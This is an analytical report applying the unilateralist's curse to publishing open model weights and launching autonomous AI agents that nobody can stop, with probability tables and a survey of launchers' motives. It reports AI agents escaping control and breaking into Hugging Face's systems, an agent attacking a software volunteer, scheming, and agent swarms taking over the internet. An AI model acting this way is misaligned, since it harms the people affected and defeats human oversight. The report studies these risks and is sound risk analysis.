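# The Unilateralist's Curse and the Release of Autonomous AI Agents

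## What the unilateralist's curse is, and what it means to release an autonomous agent

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of groups to take a step that affects everyone more often than is good when any single member can take it. This happens even if all the members mean well, because the member who thinks best of the step can take it without the others' agreement. Three Oxford researchers introduced the idea in a working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist’s Curse*. Their full-length article in the journal *Social Epistemology*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, also proposed a remedy.

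Most of their cases come from nuclear physics, biotechnology, journalism and the climate. Two acts in artificial intelligence are similar. A company can publish a capable AI model it has trained, so that anyone can copy and run it. A person who has such a model can set it to work on a goal, with access to the internet and perhaps to money, and give up the means of stopping it. In both cases, it helps little that everyone else in the same position has decided against doing so.

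### The curse in words

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a number of actors, each able to carry out some initiative alone. (They call them "agents", but this report uses "actors" for the people, companies and governments that decide, because engineers now use "agent" for a kind of software.) The initiative's true value is its contribution to the common good, which may be positive or negative and is the same whoever carries it out. None of the actors knows this value, so each estimates it independently and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero.

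Actors may overestimate or underestimate an initiative's value. If the initiative is harmful, most of them will probably recognize this and hold back. But it goes ahead if even one actor overestimates its value by enough, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will do so. A short formula gives this probability.

The best-known historical case in the 2016 paper is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the middle of the nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have imported them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two shipped from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". They bred, stripped large areas of farmland and became the country's most hated pest. Once Austin's rabbits were loose, the restraint of every other landowner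 made no difference. The story is limited as evidence for the curse, because nobody knows how many of Austin's neighbors had thought about importing rabbits and decided against it. Austin also looked forward to hunting them, so he was not acting only for the common good.

A second, simpler case is hypothetical. Suppose that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the atmosphere, and each decides separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. Its decision overrides the other nineteen, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

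If actors follow the rule "go ahead whenever my own estimate is favorable", then over many such occasions the group will carry out too many initiatives, and the extra ones will be bad. This does not imply that any particular lone act is a mistake. The example leaves open whether the twentieth nation was wrong, since nineteen governments can misjudge a question that one gets right.

Auction theorists had already described a problem with the same structure, the winner's curse. Several bidders each estimate what an item is worth. If the estimates average out near the true value, the highest is above it, and because the highest bidder wins, the winner has probably paid too much. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has overestimated. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, also starts from the point that the winner has valued the item more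 highly than every other participant, and adds that the participants may include everyone in the world with an interest in it.

The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse differ in what the actors want. A bidder wants the item only if it is worth the price to her, whereas the actors in the 2016 paper want the initiative only if it is good for everyone. The difference also affects how they learn from mistakes. A bidder who overpays bears the loss herself, so she has a reason to bid lower next time. When a unilateralist errs, the loss falls on the whole group, and the person who caused it may hardly notice.

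### A bias that no single member has

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor cares only about the common good and is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it, so no individual actor is biased toward action. These assumptions rule out greed and wishful thinking, two explanations that come readily to mind when somebody takes a risk that others have declined to take.

The bias toward acting comes from how the group turns estimates into a decision. Suppose five people judge a project whose true value is −1, and their estimates are −2.2, −1.6, −0.9, −0.4 and +0.3. The average is −0.96, close to the true value, so if the five acted on it they would leave the project alone. But if any of them may proceed alone, the fifth will, even though the other four correctly judged the project's value to be negative.

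Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse is the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As they read it, the theorem says that when the members of a group are each more likely right than wrong, and err independently, their average judgment gets closer to the truth as the group grows. The highest judgment in the group, however, moves further above the truth with each member added. Adding well-informed and well-intentioned people therefore improves a jury but makes matters worse when any one of them can act alone.

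Checking the actors' motives or competence may therefore shrink the problem but does not remove it. Competent actors make smaller errors, but some error remains, and the largest error in favor of acting still determines whether anyone acts. Assuming pure altruism isolates this effect. Real actors have other motives, which can push toward release or against it. A company may publish a model to win customers from a rival, or keep one closed because it sells access to it. An actor who cares little about the harm, or who wants it, adds a danger separate from the curse.

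The unilateralist's curse is worse when an initiative is irreversible. If others can reverse an initiative, the group still loses the resources spent on reversing it, and may end up in a wasteful conflict between those who want it done and those who want it undone. If nobody can reverse it, the first actor who wrongly goes ahead decides the matter for everyone, whereas an actor who wrongly holds back can reconsider later.

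Bostrom and colleagues call any setting of this kind a unilateralist situation. They include the reverse case, in which each member can block an outcome alone, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. In these cases the most pessimistic member, or spoiler, decides, and the group does too few good things.

### Models, weights, safeguards and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. During training, its developers repeatedly adjust a very large collection of numbers, called the weights, until the outputs are good, rather than writing out the rules the model follows. The weights contain what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions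 of dollars. Someone who obtains the finished weights pays none of that and needs only the computers to run them.

Developers give the public different degrees of access to their models. Some models are never released. Others are available only through an application or an interface that customers' software can call, and their weights stay on the provider's machines. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers who publish weights don't publish the training data and training code.

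People mostly alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it on additional data after the main training has ended. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one to work in a language with few speakers. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Since fine-tuning only changes the weights, a person who has the weights can also use it to remove those refusals.

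Besides training models to refuse some requests, developers use safeguards such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs and monitoring how customers use it. The filters and monitoring work because the provider runs the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads open weights runs the model elsewhere, with filters and monitoring only if they install them.

An AI agent is a model that engineers have equipped with a goal and with software that lets it browse the web, write and run code, create files or pass work to other agents. Bengio and colleagues define an agent by its ability to carry out complex tasks in this way "with little to no human oversight". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the important difference from earlier generative models is that agents act, with direct effects on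 the systems they connect to. Agents are no longer rare, and the same report describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Its owner can still have a good deal of control. For example, the owner of an agent that books travel or repairs software may read its logs every evening and can switch it off at any time.

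### Two separate acts: release and launch

A gene drive makes nearly all the offspring of an altered organism inherit the alteration. Bostrom and colleagues noticed that one person acting alone could do harm with this technique in two ways, by releasing an altered mosquito into the wild or by publishing the instructions for making one. Someone could likewise release an autonomous agent or publish the instructions for making one, and different people are in a position to do each.

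In this report, a release means a developer publishing a model's weights. Writers on AI often use the word for any way of making a model available, including paid access over the internet, but only publishing the weights puts a model beyond its developer's control. A launch means a person starting an autonomous agent and giving up, or never having had, the means to stop it. The developer is like the author of the instructions, and the launcher is like the person who opens the mosquito cage.

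If several developers have models of about the same ability, any one of them can make that ability public by releasing its model, even if the others keep theirs private. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all published model weights, and Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, so more than a few developers could already make this decision. A release affects people who had no part in the decision, across borders and regardless of what their governments prefer.

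The developer also cannot take the release back. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies on other people's machines survive. If the developer later fixes a flaw, people who have the old version can keep using it.

People also honestly disagree about the value of a release, and this kind of disagreement is what gives rise to the curse. Open weights let researchers inspect a model closely, let poorly funded groups build on work they could never have afforded, and let users keep sensitive data on their own machines. The same openness helps people who want to do harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, estimating how much a release will raise or lower risk is complex and depends on context. When careful people can disagree about whether a release does more good than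 harm, their estimates of its value vary widely, and the most favorable one may be far from the truth.

One person can also launch an autonomous agent without anyone else's consent. Even if every other owner supervises their agents carefully, that does not restrain the one who doesn't. An agent that sends messages, spends money or enters other people's computers affects those people directly. The *Singapore Consensus* includes interruptibility and human oversight among its ten principles for managing agents, and someone who launches an autonomous agent deliberately gives up at least interruptibility.

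A launch is less clearly hard to undo than a release of weights. The launcher may have no off switch, but the agent still runs on a machine whose owner can unplug it. If the agent depends on a closed model, the provider can cut off its access. A launch is therefore hardest to undo when the launcher holds the weights and the agent can find somewhere else to run. How well agents can find other places to run is an empirical question, and the seriousness of a single launch depends on the answer.

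Launches also fit the 2016 model imperfectly because it assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. Two launchers may use different AI models, set different goals and supply different sums of money, so one agent may be harmless and another dangerous. It is better to think of launches as a family of similar initiatives, each with its own value. The curse still applies, because each launcher acts on their own estimate and people who would have judged otherwise have no say.

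Both acts are deliberate, unlike an agent's escape. A launcher decides to set an agent running without control. When agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they did what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls dangerous things "that no human directed". The curse is a theory about decisions, and in an escape nobody has weighed the outcome and judged it good. It may still apply to the earlier choice to build such a system or to test it with its safeguards reduced. Whether an agent was launched depends on what the person intended. If an owner means to keep an agent under control and loses it, that is an accident, even if the agent then does exactly what a launched one would.

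## How the number of actors sets the chance of a release

Bostrom and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one actor takes a harmful step, based on how harmful the step is, how much the actors' judgments vary, and how many actors there are.

### The formula

In the basic model, N actors each estimate an initiative's true value, V*. Each actor's estimate is V* + d, where d is that actor's error. The errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's. They all come from the same distribution, F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

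For a harmful initiative with V* = −1, an actor's estimate comes out above zero only if the error is greater than +1. In general the error has to be greater than −V*. The probability that a given actor holds back is therefore F(−V*). For nobody to act, all N actors must hold back, and because their errors are independent, the probability of this is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. What remains is the probability that at least one of them acts:

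P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the formula with errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of these errors fall between −1 and 1, so an initiative with V* = −1 is bad by roughly the size of a typical error. The table gives the chance that at least one actor goes ahead.

| Number of actors | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
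|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.54% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 74.1% |

A release with V* = −1 is a controversial one. About one careful developer in six would judge it worthwhile, and with five such developers it is more likely than not to happen. (The 2016 paper puts the point at which the chance passes 50% at four actors, but the exact figure for four is a shade under.)

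If an act has V* = −3, only about one judge in 740 would think it did more good than harm. A plan to launch an agent with money, internet access and no off switch might be such an act. If five people are able to carry it out, the chance that at least one of them does is below 1%. If a thousand people are able to, the chance is about three in four, even though they are just as careful and well-meaning as the five.

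When each actor's chance of error is small, the chance that at least one actor errs is at first roughly that figure times the number of actors. It then levels off, reaching about 63% when the number of actors equals one divided by each actor's chance of error. The chance reaches 50% with about 30 actors at V* = −2 and a little over 500 at V* = −3.

With more actors, more bad initiatives go ahead, and the greatest expected loss comes from worse initiatives. The expected loss is the size of V* multiplied by the chance that somebody acts. With five actors, it is greatest, at 0.58, when V* is close to −1. At −3 the loss is only 0.02, because it is very rare for any of the five to make so large a mistake. With a thousand actors, the expected loss is greatest near V* = −2.7, where it reaches 2.6.

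In an endnote to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues prove that the chance rises toward certainty as actors are added, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is bad by more than that limit. For instance, if no one could be wrong by more than 2.5, an initiative with V* = −3 would never go ahead, even with a million actors. The normal distribution has no such limit, but it makes large errors rare, and the right-hand column of the table depends heavily on how rare they are. If one actor in 100 made a large enough error, instead of one in 740, the chance with a hundred actors would be 63%, not 13%. The normal distribution is a convenient choice for illustration, and for real judgments about AI the figures at V* = −3 could be off by a large factor in either direction.

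### Errors that developers share

Of the assumptions, independence fits AI developers worst. Bostrom and colleagues note that real actors' information is probably not independent.

A simple way to relax the assumption is to split each error into a part that all the actors share and a part that is private to each. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), which simulates panels of AI models giving advice, does this with a single number, ρ. The error of actor i becomes

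dᵢ = √ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

where Z₀ is the shared part, εᵢ is the private part, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The share of the variance that the actors have in common is ρ. At ρ = 0 their errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 the whole group makes a single judgment, so it is no more dangerous than one actor.

Suppose half the variance in the actors' errors is shared (ρ = 0.5). At V* = −3, the chance that somebody acts falls from 12.6% to about 6% for 100 actors, and from 74% to about 17% for 1,000. At V* = −1 with ten actors, it falls from 82% to 54%. A single actor's chance of acting does not change, because the variance of its total error is the same as before. The group's chance falls because the actors' errors are no longer independent. When the shared error is pessimistic, even the most optimistic private error among a thousand actors is seldom large enough to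 make anyone act.

Shared errors weaken the curse but don't remove it. Even with shared errors, 1,000 actors are about three times as likely as 100 to include one who goes ahead. Shared errors also make it far more likely that everyone is wrong at once. At V* = −1, the chance that all ten of ten actors go ahead is about one in 100 million if their errors are independent and about one in 200 if half the variance is shared. The simulations of AI advisers show the same effect. When each of fourteen advisers is right 70% of the time, all fourteen are wrong on about one question in twenty million if their errors are independent, and on about one in 66 at ρ = 0.5.

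AI developers probably share errors, because they read the same research and test their models on many of the same benchmarks. A hazard that no benchmark covers is missing from everyone's estimate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a set of papers that each indicate that a new agent is unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. If all the papers rest on one theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they fail together, and a developer who counts them as separate pieces of evidence will be overconfident. Safeguards can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

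Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models, and this probably adds to the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after accounting for accurate models agreeing more often. Launchers could share errors in a similar way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that many agents are likely to run on a small number of similar underlying models. A thousand launchers who trust the same model may therefore all make the same mistake about it.

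Commercial pressure is a less technical reason why developers may make similar errors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, and competition that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems was among the five they thought most severe. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years if organizations carry on as they are. A company under such pressure may release a model it believes to be harmful, which is a matter of motive. But it may also come to believe the model is safe because that suits it, and if its rivals are under the same pressure, their estimates will drift in the same direction.

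This last possibility is a different problem from the curse. The shared part in the formula above is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, whereas shared optimism always raises developers' estimates. Suppose that every developer overrates releases by 2, on top of the usual random error. A release with a true value of −3 then looks like −1 to the typical developer, and a developer acting alone has a 15.9% chance of publishing it, over a hundred times the 0.13% in the table. Bostrom and colleagues say in an endnote that this kind of bias raises the risk but is "unrelated to the curse".

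Counting the developers does not reveal a bias they share. Cutting their number from ten to one would lower the chance of a release from 82% to 16%, but an unbiased developer would almost never have published the model. Comparing the developers' judgments may not reveal the bias either. If ten developers independently approve a release, that is strong evidence that the release is good. If they approve it because they ran the same tests and wanted the same customers, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion. Detecting the bias would require checking their estimates against something outside the group, such as what happened after earlier releases.

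### How far judgments of the risk differ

The table uses a single spread of judgments, but the chance of a release depends on the size of V* relative to that spread. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles, an initiative with V* = −3 becomes as likely to be undertaken as one with V* = −1.5 in the table. The chance that a given actor undertakes it rises from 0.13% to 6.7%, and the chance that at least one of ten does rises from 1.3% to 50%. Ten actors who disagree widely can therefore be as likely to produce a release as hundreds who agree closely.

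Armstrong expects people to disagree most about tail risks, which are small probabilities of extreme harm. Such disasters are so rare that there is little data on them, so people have to rely on theoretical models, which can lead to very different conclusions. He considers future AI one of the clearest cases because it is also new and under-regulated.

AI researchers disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyzed the 1,321 answers to it. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0%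 to 70%.

That range implies that at least one researcher in twenty put the risk at zero or very near it. Someone who sees no such risk has no reason to hold back a model or an agent because of it. If one researcher in twenty holds this view, a random group of fourteen is more likely than not to include at least one of them, and a group of 100 almost certainly does. The researchers at zero may be right, and some of those at 70% may be badly wrong, but the curse requires only that someone at the low end of the range is able to act.

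Newer polls are smaller and show no less disagreement. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and about 8% found it not at all plausible, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

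Some of the spread comes from people picturing different futures. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The experts also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments into protective measures. Experts differ even when questions are worded this carefully. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of all the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

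These surveys are an imperfect guide to V* because they measure opinions about the danger of AI as a whole, not the value of a particular release or launch. That value also depends on the benefits, which people dispute too, so estimates of V* may vary more widely than estimates of risk. People sometimes disagree even on whether V* is positive or negative. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, says that building superintelligent AI with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". The same report quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks the danger of an AI takeover is overblown and calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger. Someone who accepts Scher's view has a strong reason to keep the weights of a very capable model private, while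 someone who accepts LeCun's would see publishing them as a guard against the worst outcome.

People who build AI disagree about the risks of autonomous agents. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). A launcher who shares Amodei's view will value a launch very differently from one who thinks such warnings are hype, even if they are equally well-meaning.

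Surveys cannot measure the shared part of the error, because a bias common to all 1,321 researchers would shift the middle of their answers without changing the spread. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, and their answers clustered around 10%, with a fifth of the researchers' spread. He doubts that this agreement reflects independent judgments, because the models have probably absorbed the same published surveys. A launcher who asks three different models whether a plan is too dangerous may therefore learn little more than by asking one.

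### Where the formula is little help

Everything above assumes that V* is negative. When V* is positive, having more actors helps. A single actor is too pessimistic to undertake an initiative with V* = +1 nearly 16% of the time, but five independent actors are all too pessimistic only about once in 10,000 times. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives historical examples, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, who acted on their own judgment and did great good.

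The formula cannot determine whether a given release is of this kind, because the actors don't know V*. It does show what happens if they cannot tell good releases from bad in advance. If a release is as likely to have a value of +1 as −1, and each developer publishes whenever its own estimate is positive, the average gain is 0.34 with one developer, 0.21 with five and 0.09 with ten. The gain falls because almost every good release would happen anyway, so the extra developers mostly add bad ones. If good releases are much more common than bad ones, extra developers do little harm. The dispute over open weights is partly about how common good releases are.

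The curse also explains little when there are few actors and the harm is plain. Four or five developers considering a release at V* = −3 have about a half-percent chance of releasing by mistake. If such a group publishes a model that nearly everyone thinks is dangerous, shared optimism or private interest is a more likely explanation than random error in the estimates. This doesn't apply to launching agents, because far more people can start an agent than can train a leading model.

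The formula also assumes that nobody learns from the others' decisions. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the same expression, 1 − (1 − p)^n, a naive way to estimate the chance that one of many copies of an AI system causes a disaster. If developers catch one system trying to copy its own weights out, they will watch the rest more closely, so the risk is closer to the chance that an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one. Launches could work similarly, since an early one that visibly goes wrong without doing much harm could put others off. This helps only if the early failures are survivable, and a release of weights can't be undone.

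*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the formula's result but stresses that it applies to naive actors, who take their own estimates at face value. Actors who allow for the curse would demand a higher estimate before acting. In many fields, an actor's mistake is also not final. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should still pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Published weights go through no comparable check before people download them.

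Finally, the formula gives the chance that somebody acts, not the difference that any one actor makes. At V* = −1, the first actor adds 15.9 percentage points to the chance, the tenth adds 3.4 and the hundredth almost nothing. A developer who holds back while ninety-nine others decide for themselves therefore changes the chance of a release very little, though this may delay it. The same is true if somebody outside the group is certain to act. A person who wants the harm can act without misjudging V*, and if one such person is able and determined to launch a dangerous agent, the chance is already 100%, however careful everyone else is.

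## Who launches autonomous agents on purpose: the optimistic, the reckless and the malicious

The formula in the last section assumes that all actors want what is best for everyone and differ only in how far they misjudge it. It is therefore of little help in predicting who will launch an agent that nobody can stop. People might do that for money or attention, out of conviction, or because they want to cause harm.

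### Adding motives to the model

The model can include such motives if each actor gets one more quantity. Actor i then goes ahead if

V* + dᵢ + bᵢ > 0

As before, V* is the step's true value to everyone and dᵢ is the actor's error in estimating it. The new term, bᵢ, covers the actor's personal reasons for or against the step, apart from its value to everyone. Hope of profit or fame makes it positive, and fear of prosecution makes it negative. In the 2016 paper, it is zero for everyone.

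Better information, such as test results or a frank talk with people who decided against the launch, reduces the error. It doesn't change the personal term, because a desire for publicity, for example, is not an error. The table shows the chance that one actor launches at V* = −3 as the standard deviation of the error shrinks.

| Personal term | Error of 1 | Error of 0.5 | Error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
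| 0 | 0.13% | about one in a billion | practically zero |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.997% |

Good information almost rules out a launch by an actor with a personal term of 0 or 2, but makes a launch nearly certain if the term is 4. An actor with a term of 4 wants to launch more than the harm deters them, so they would hold back only if they overestimated the harm. The dividing line is a personal term of 3, which exactly offsets the harm.

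An optimistic actor has a personal term near zero and a large error, so they can change their mind when they learn new facts, though sometimes too late. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, but the project continued without him.

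A reckless actor's decision depends on how V* splits into benefits and harm. Suppose an agent would bring benefits of 1 and harm of 4, so that V* = −3. Someone who estimates both correctly but counts only a fifth of the harm values the launch at 1 − 0.8 = +0.2 and goes ahead. If the harm were 8, the same person would value the launch at −0.6 and hold back. Evidence of severe enough harm can therefore still stop a reckless actor, unless they give harm no weight at all.

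A malicious actor counts the harm as a gain. If they value each unit of harm at half a unit, the same launch is worth +3 to them when the harm is 4 and +5 when it is 8. A convincing report that an agent would be catastrophic deters an optimist and may deter a reckless person, but it makes the agent more attractive to someone who wants a catastrophe.

One actor with a strong motive can make a launch likely even if all the others are careful. Ten careful actors have a 1.3% chance of producing a launch at V* = −3. If one of the ten has a personal term of 4, the chance rises to 84.3%, almost all of it due to that actor. Moderate motives also matter when many people can act. Suppose that, among a thousand potential launchers, 990 have no personal stake and ten have a personal term of 2. On average, the 990 will produce 1.3 launches and the ten will produce 1.6, so one percent of the people would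 account for more than half of the launches.

The 2016 paper's remedy, the principle of conformity, is meant for people "acting out of concern for the common good". The ten in this example act only partly out of that concern, and a malicious actor doesn't act out of it at all.

Ideology fits the model awkwardly. Someone who thinks AI ought to replace humanity would deny having a personal term and say that everyone else is wrong about V*. The model has a single common good, which people can only judge more or less accurately, but real people also disagree about what is good. Bostrom and colleagues observe that disagreements often persist after everyone has had the same briefing and talked it over, and differing values may be part of the reason. For predicting behavior, it makes sense to count an ideological conviction in the personal term, since safety tests won't change it, though a good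 argument might.

### Why anyone would want an agent nobody can switch off

Curiosity is the mildest motive. According to Longterm Wiki, the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a software volunteer in February 2026, described the project as a social experiment to see whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. An experimenter also has a reason not to intervene, because correcting every misstep would show what the owner will allow rather than what the agent will do.

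The desire to be noticed is a closely related motive. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a thought experiment about a bomb that anybody could build. Bostrom expects some of the people who work out the secret to share it to impress their colleagues, and others to publish it because they oppose the ban on it and want to show that the ban doesn't work. Software has both kinds of people, and showing that a safeguard fails can make someone's reputation in the field.

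The commercial argument for autonomy is that an agent works faster if it doesn't have to wait for approval. In a May 2023 blog post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expected companies fighting for market share and armed forces preparing for cyberwar to find that their systems became stronger with more autonomy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes managers handing AI one decision after another to keep up with faster rivals who have already done so, though nobody means to give up authority.

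The profit motive better explains why someone would leave an agent unsupervised than why they would make it impossible to stop. An owner who can't stop an agent may not be able to collect its earnings or redirect it when the market changes, so a sensible profit seeker would keep an off switch but seldom use it. The exception is a business that other people would want to shut down, such as fraud or extortion, where an agent the police can't stop is worth more than a controllable one.

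Some people think AI should be free of human control, or should succeed humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) collects statements of this view from prominent people. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs and has called keeping them under human control "speciesist". The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber accepts that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and finds beauty in being a small part of a universe moving toward greater complexity. Richard Sutton, another leading AI scientist, asks "why shouldn't those who are the smartest become powerful?" and says people should not resist succession.

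Hendrycks and colleagues group these men with "accelerationism", the ideology of developing AI as fast as possible without restrictions, and warn that such beliefs could lead people to unleash agents. But holding these beliefs doesn't obviously lead to releasing an agent. A person who hopes that a wiser successor will inherit the world has no particular reason to release a crude agent that spams and steals, and might think it would disgrace the cause. The belief would matter more if the person launching an agent saw it as a worthy successor.

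People can also launch autonomous agents out of affection. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that people will form emotional bonds with chatbots and that some will demand rights or autonomy for them. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may see switching it off as killing it, and running it where nobody can reach it as rescuing it.

Finally, some people would launch an agent to do harm. People who have committed atrocities have often believed that the harm was deserved or necessary. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway to bring about the end of the world, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Bengio traces such violence to anger at injustice, to hatred that comes from racism, conspiracy theories or cults, and to psychosis. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people who lose their livelihoods to automation could want to retaliate.

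### The few who would choose destruction

Bostrom (2019) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that some small fraction of humanity would choose almost any act, however self-defeating or immoral. The motives he lists for mass destruction are hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion, and wanting to see what would happen. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them.

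How much this matters depends on how many people have the means to launch a catastrophic agent. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, and the people with the means are a random sample of humanity, a group of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including at least one such person. The chance rises to 9.5% for 100,000 people and 63% for a million. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people could create a new pathogen. On the same assumptions, there is a 3% chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual. If AI assistants made a hundred times as many people capable of it, the chance would be 95%.

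Nobody has measured the residual, and other figures in this literature are even harder to use. In discussing who might want to unleash agents to cause harm, Hendrycks and colleagues note that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population, which is 30,000 times Bostrom's one in a million. But a personality disorder is very different from a wish to kill millions of people, and almost nobody with such a disorder tries to do it. Skilled people may also differ from a random sample, since long training probably screens out some unstable people. Still, Aum Shinrikyo was an organized group with apocalyptic aims and enough knowledge of chemistry to kill.

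Bengio had made a closely related argument about AI in his 2023 post, writing that once the recipe for a rogue AI is available, one or a few genocidal humans are enough to build one. Such people are rare and have so far lacked the means, which a public recipe would give them. Building a nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of capital and expertise, and the bomb destroys one city, while a user could give a capable AI system its goal in an ordinary sentence.

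Bengio suggests reducing the number of potential killers through less poverty and injustice, better education and worldwide mental health care. But Bostrom estimates that even halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only about 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them a catastrophe would take. It might be one, ten or ten thousand, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving their number prevents the catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about three-tenths of a power of ten, so if the possibilities span four powers of ten, halving helps in about 7.5% of cases.

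This arithmetic applies to a technology that ordinary people can use. Cutting the residual helps much more when few people have the means. In the example with 100,000 able people, halving it nearly halves the chance, from 9.5% to 4.9%. With ten million, halving it lowers the chance only from almost 100% to 99.3%. Bostrom accepts that screening can make a difference in the early years of a dangerous technology, when using it still takes specialized skills and equipment. An AI laboratory can screen the staff who have access to its best model, but nobody screens the people who download agent software.

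Technical progress on safe AI doesn't solve this problem either. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes building AI systems that try to understand the world without pursuing goals, and using them as monitors and guardrails for agents. An optimistic launcher might install such a guardrail, but someone who wants a rogue agent would leave it out.

### ChaosGPT and the matplotlib agent

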